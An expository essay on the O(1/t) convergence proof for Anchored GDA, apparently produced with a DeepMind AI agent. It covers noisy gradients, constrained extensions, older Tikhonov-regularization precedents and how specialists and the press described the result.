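With exact gradients there is therefore little practical reason to choose Anchored GDA, because storing one extra vector gives a much better rate. The new theorem's constants are also loose, but the algorithm actually takes the four million steps on L = xy, so a sharper proof would not remove the difference in speed. Needing to know K is less of a disadvantage here, since EAG and GOMA also set their step sizes from K.

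The theorem is mainly of theoretical interest. Cai and Zheng arrange the methods from plain gradient descent to the optimal methods, with two separate remedies in between, a look-ahead and an anchor. Either remedy alone gives O(1/t), and both together give O(1/t²). Before April 2026, the known rate for the anchor alone was slightly worse than the rate for the look-ahead alone.

### Whether another schedule could do better

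The lower bound of Yoon and Ryu applies to Anchored GDA but doesn't rule out schedules with rates between 1/t and 1/t². The earlier comparison of exponents suggests, only heuristically, that ordinary schedules can't achieve these rates, even if α and β are not powers of t. On L = xy, stability requires β to be at least about α²/2, so the anchor's error of about β²/α² is at least about β/2, and β can't shrink much faster than 1/t. This assumes that α and β change slowly enough for the point to follow the solution of the modified problem.

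A schedule that jumps can escape the argument. Suppose β(1) = 1 and α(0) = α(1) = α. The first two steps of Anchored GDA are then

z(1) = z(0) − αG(z(0)) and z(2) = z(0) − αG(z(1)),

which is exactly one extragradient step from z(0). Full anchor weight turns the first step into a trial step.

The trick is more powerful on linear problems, where G(z) = M(z − z*) for some matrix M. On these problems, any gradient method with fixed coefficients, including EAG, ends at z* + P(M)(z(0) − z*) for some polynomial P with P(0) = 1. Horner's rule evaluates a polynomial by alternately multiplying and adding a constant. Anchored GDA with β = 1 works the same way, since each step multiplies z(t) − z* by −α(t)M and adds z(0) − z*. With suitable step sizes, which may be negative and very uneven, it can therefore get arbitrarily close to EAG's final point using the same number of gradients.

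Linear problems alone therefore cannot rule out a rate of 1/t² for a run of known length. Such a jumping schedule might fail badly on nonlinear problems, and it guarantees nothing about the points before the last, whereas the theorem of Surina and colleagues covers every t. Whether jumping schedules can beat 1/t in general seems to be an open question.

Nobody seems to have published a lower bound for Anchored GDA itself. The closest published bound is for a narrower class of methods, which includes extragradient. Yoon and Ryu report that Golowich and colleagues proved in 2020 that these methods cannot converge faster than order 1/t at the last iterate. Methods in this class apply the same update at every step. Anchored GDA changes its coefficients and pulls each iterate back toward z(0), so it lies outside the class, as EAG does.

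### Noisy gradients

The theorem does not cover the noisy gradients that motivated the method, and for those the new schedule turns out to be a poor choice. Suppose that each gradient on L = Kxy has an independent random error with mean zero and expected squared length σ². Let e(t) be the expected squared distance between the noisy run and an exact run from the same start. Then

e(t+1) = ((1 − β(t))² + K²α(t)²)e(t) + α(t)²σ².

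Under the new schedule, each step multiplies e(t) by about 1 − (2γ − 1)/t and adds about σ²/(K²t). The shrinkage and the added noise are both of order 1/t, so e(t) settles at σ²/(K²(2γ − 1)) instead of falling to zero. The expected squared gradient norm levels off at σ²/(2γ − 1), which for γ = 2 is a third of the noise variance.

Shorter steps reduce the error from noise. If α(t) is proportional to 1/t^p and β(t) to 1/t, the noise contributes an error of order 1/t^(2p−1) and the anchor contributes an error of order 1/t^(2−2p). The two errors have the same order, 1/√t, at p = 3/4, which is well inside the range 1/2 < p < 1 covered by the 2019 theorem. The error from noise is largest at p = 1/2, the case the AI agent settled.

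Sohrabi and colleagues proved the rate O(1/√t) for the expected squared gradient norm with these powers. They describe their method as a simplified form of GOMA:

y(t) = β(t)x(0) + (1 − β(t))x(t),

x(t+1) = y(t) − η(t)G(y(t)).

Substituting the second line into the first, one step later, gives

y(t+1) = y(t) − (1 − β(t+1))η(t)G(y(t)) + β(t+1)(x(0) − y(t)).

So the points y(t), where the method evaluates its gradients, are exactly the iterates of Anchored GDA with step size (1 − β(t+1))η(t) and anchor weight β(t+1). Their noise theorem is therefore about essentially the same algorithm.

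The proof compares the noisy run with an exact one, as the calculation above does. Sohrabi and colleagues credit this strategy to ChatGPT, which proposed it after finding a sign error that invalidated an earlier version of their analysis.

Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, extended the noise result to problems with constraints. They call the comparison of the two runs a "simple and powerful idea". For the exact run, they adapted Cai and Zheng's proof, using steps of order 1/t^(3/4) instead of 1/t^(1/2). Their theorem also allows the noise to grow with the distance from the starting point, which can happen when x and y are unbounded.

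Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, and another group had each obtained a rate of 1/T^(1/4) for a version of the duality gap when the user fixes the number of steps T in advance, but only 1/t^(1/5) when the run can stop at any time. Kim and Alacaoglu removed this discrepancy by bounding a version of the gradient norm first and then the gap, which gave them 1/t^(1/4) without a fixed stopping time.

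Steps of order 1/√t work under noise if the gradient estimates improve during the run. Kim and Alacaoglu's second method evaluates the same random sample at the current and previous points. Much of the noise cancels in the difference, which the method uses to update a running estimate of the gradient. With steps proportional to 1/√(t + 1) and anchor weight 1/(t + 1), the expected gradient norm falls like 1/√t, or 1/t after squaring. The step size and anchor weight follow the same powers of t as in the new schedule, and the proof is an induction modelled on Cai and Zheng's. However, the method loses the advantage of a single gradient evaluation per step, and it cannot be used where each sample allows only one evaluation, as in a repeated game.

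### Older names for the same iteration

Kim and Alacaoglu remark that the algorithm has appeared under "many different names". If there is an earlier proof of the O(1/t) rate, it might well be in a paper that never mentions anchoring.

One older name is iterative Tikhonov regularization. Tikhonov regularization replaces a monotone operator G by G(z) + rz for a small r > 0, which has a single, well-behaved zero, and then lets r shrink. Solving each regularized problem accurately is costly. As *On the resolution of misspecified convex optimization and monotone variational inequality problems* (2014) explains, the iterative version takes just one gradient step for each value of r:

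z(t+1) = z(t) − α(t)(G(z(t)) + r(t)z(t)).

If we place the origin at the starting point, this is Anchored GDA with β(t) = α(t)r(t). The algorithm is therefore older than the 2019 paper that named it, and the 2014 work credits the iteration to earlier authors.

Results in this tradition usually prove convergence without giving a rate for the gradient. The 2014 analysis shows that the distance between the iterates and the solutions of the regularized problems tends to zero. *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (2020) uses a similar iteration for players who must estimate their gradients, and proves that a version with exact gradients converges to the equilibrium closest to the origin.

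The traditional argument does not easily give the new rate either. It tracks the distance from z(t) to the solution of the current regularized problem. Under the new schedule with γ = 2, each step shrinks this distance by a fraction of about 3/(2t). But the regularized solution also moves at each step, and for a general monotone G the standard bound on that movement is about 1/(2t) times the initial distance to z*. The shrinkage and this bound are equal when the tracked distance is a third of the initial distance to z*, so this argument alone doesn't even show that the tracked distance tends to zero.

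Surina and colleagues avoid this difficulty by bounding the steps d(t) = z(t+1) − z(t). By the update rule, ‖d(t)‖/α(t) is the length of the regularized gradient at z(t). They therefore bound how nearly z(t) solves the current regularized problem, rather than its distance from the solution.

That idea also has precedents. *A Unifying View of Anchoring via Operator-Side Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) sets out a general proof pattern for anchored methods, which is to show that the points stay bounded, derive a recurrence for the error in the moving regularized problem, and then remove the bias from the regularization. The three steps of the DeepMind proof fit this pattern closely. According to the same paper, Shoham Sabach and Shimrit Shtern gave an explicit bound of order 1/t on ‖z(t) − T(z(t))‖ for Halpern's original iteration in 2017, after earlier researchers had extracted effective rates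 from convergence proofs.

Those results require T to be nonexpansive. *Tikhonov regularization of monotone operator flows not only ensures strong convergence* (2024) makes the same assumption in its discrete analysis, which obtains rates for Halpern's iteration that match those of a differential equation. A GDA step is not nonexpansive, so none of these rates applies directly to Anchored GDA.

A 2021 paper by Sucheol Lee and Donghwan Kim may be a precedent, but it is hard to classify because two sources describe its method differently. Kim and Alacaoglu write that it analysed the anchored iteration with growing batches of data. Sohrabi and colleagues list its method as needing two gradient evaluations per step, which would make it a relative of EAG rather than of Anchored GDA.

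This evidence suggests that the algorithm was old and the proof pattern familiar, but that the rate was new. Cai and Zheng, who have worked on last-iterate rates for years, treat the DeepMind preprint as the first proof of O(1/t) for the anchor-only method. An equivalent result could still exist in the large literature on regularization.

A second proof soon followed. Sohrabi and colleagues also show that their simplified method reaches O(1/t) with exact gradients. Their theorem is about the points x(t), but the distance from x(t) to the Anchored GDA iterate y(t) is β(t)‖x(0) − x(t)‖. If the points stay bounded, this distance is of order 1/t, too small to affect the rate. The paper appeared in June 2026 and cites the DeepMind preprint, so it doesn't establish priority, but it suggests that specialists could have proved the result by other methods.

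### Adding constraints

Cai and Zheng's extension covers projections, which the 2019 paper had listed as an interesting direction for future work. With constraints, the gradient doesn't have to be zero at a solution. For example, the minimum of −x for x between 0 and 1 is at x = 1, where the gradient is −1 but the boundary stops x from increasing further.

Their proof represents the boundary's effect by an auxiliary vector. Let a(t) be the point that an ordinary anchored step would reach, and z(t+1) its projection onto the permitted region. The vector

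c(t+1) = (a(t) − z(t+1))/α(t)

is the correction made by the projection, divided by the step size. The update then becomes

z(t+1) = z(t) − α(t)(G(z(t)) + c(t+1)) + β(t)(z(0) − z(t)),

which has the same form as the update without constraints. In the example, suppose that the anchor is 0 and the point has reached 1. The next step goes to 1 + α − β, and if α is larger than β, the projection brings it back to 1. So c = 1 − β/α, and G + c = −β/α, which tends to zero although G stays at −1.

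Cai and Zheng bound the steps using the fact that a projection never increases the distance between two points. The point z(t+2) is the projection of a(t+1). The point z(t+1) is the projection of z(t+1) + α(t+1)c(t+1), because moving straight out from the boundary and then projecting returns to the same point. The distance between z(t+2) and z(t+1) is therefore at most the distance between a(t+1) and z(t+1) + α(t+1)c(t+1). When they expand the difference between these last two points, the terms with c cancel, leaving the same recurrence as in the DeepMind proof.

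Only the end of the proof needs an extra estimate. The update gives a bound on G(z(t−1)) + c(t), in which the gradient belongs to the previous point and the correction to the current one. Replacing z(t−1) by z(t) adds at most K‖d(t−1)‖. This is of order 1/t, much smaller than the 1/√t bound on the gradient norm, so it changes the constant but not the rate. Their final bound is

‖G(z(t)) + c(t)‖ ≤ K(2E + γD)/√(t − 1 + γ),

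where D bounds the distance from the anchor and E is now 12γD. The proof without constraints has E + γD in place of 2E + γD.

The same argument covers regularizers, which are convex penalties that may have corners, such as |x|. A proximal step then replaces the projection. For |x|, this step moves each coordinate towards zero by α(t), stopping if it reaches zero.

### How specialists and the press describe it

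Later papers mostly take the result from Cai and Zheng's note. Kim and Alacaoglu build on the note and call its algorithm anchored gradient descent, but they do not cite the DeepMind preprint. Zheng, Li and So also cite the note. Sohrabi and colleagues mention the preprint once, in a sentence on earlier studies of anchored methods. The AI-generated proof thus entered the ordinary literature within five months, though partly under the names of the people who rewrote and extended it.

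Kim and Alacaoglu call their own bound for the exact run "definitely an unsurprising result", because more sophisticated algorithms were already known to do better. Their bound uses steps of order 1/t^(3/4) and gives a slower rate than DeepMind's, so they were not judging the agent's theorem. Their comment still indicates how specialists regard such convergence bounds when faster methods exist.

The Decoder's half-sentence about an improved bound is correct, but it omits that the bound is a guarantee for one algorithm, not a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve the problem. It also omits that other algorithms with faster rates have been known since 2021.

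The omission goes back to DeepMind's own papers. Tsoukalas and colleagues call the result "an open bound in convex optimization", and their paragraph on the theorem does not mention faster methods. Surina and colleagues cite Yoon and Ryu only in a list of anchored algorithms that need several gradient evaluations per step, and do not give Yoon and Ryu's rate. Cai and Zheng state directly below their main theorem that the rate is not optimal.
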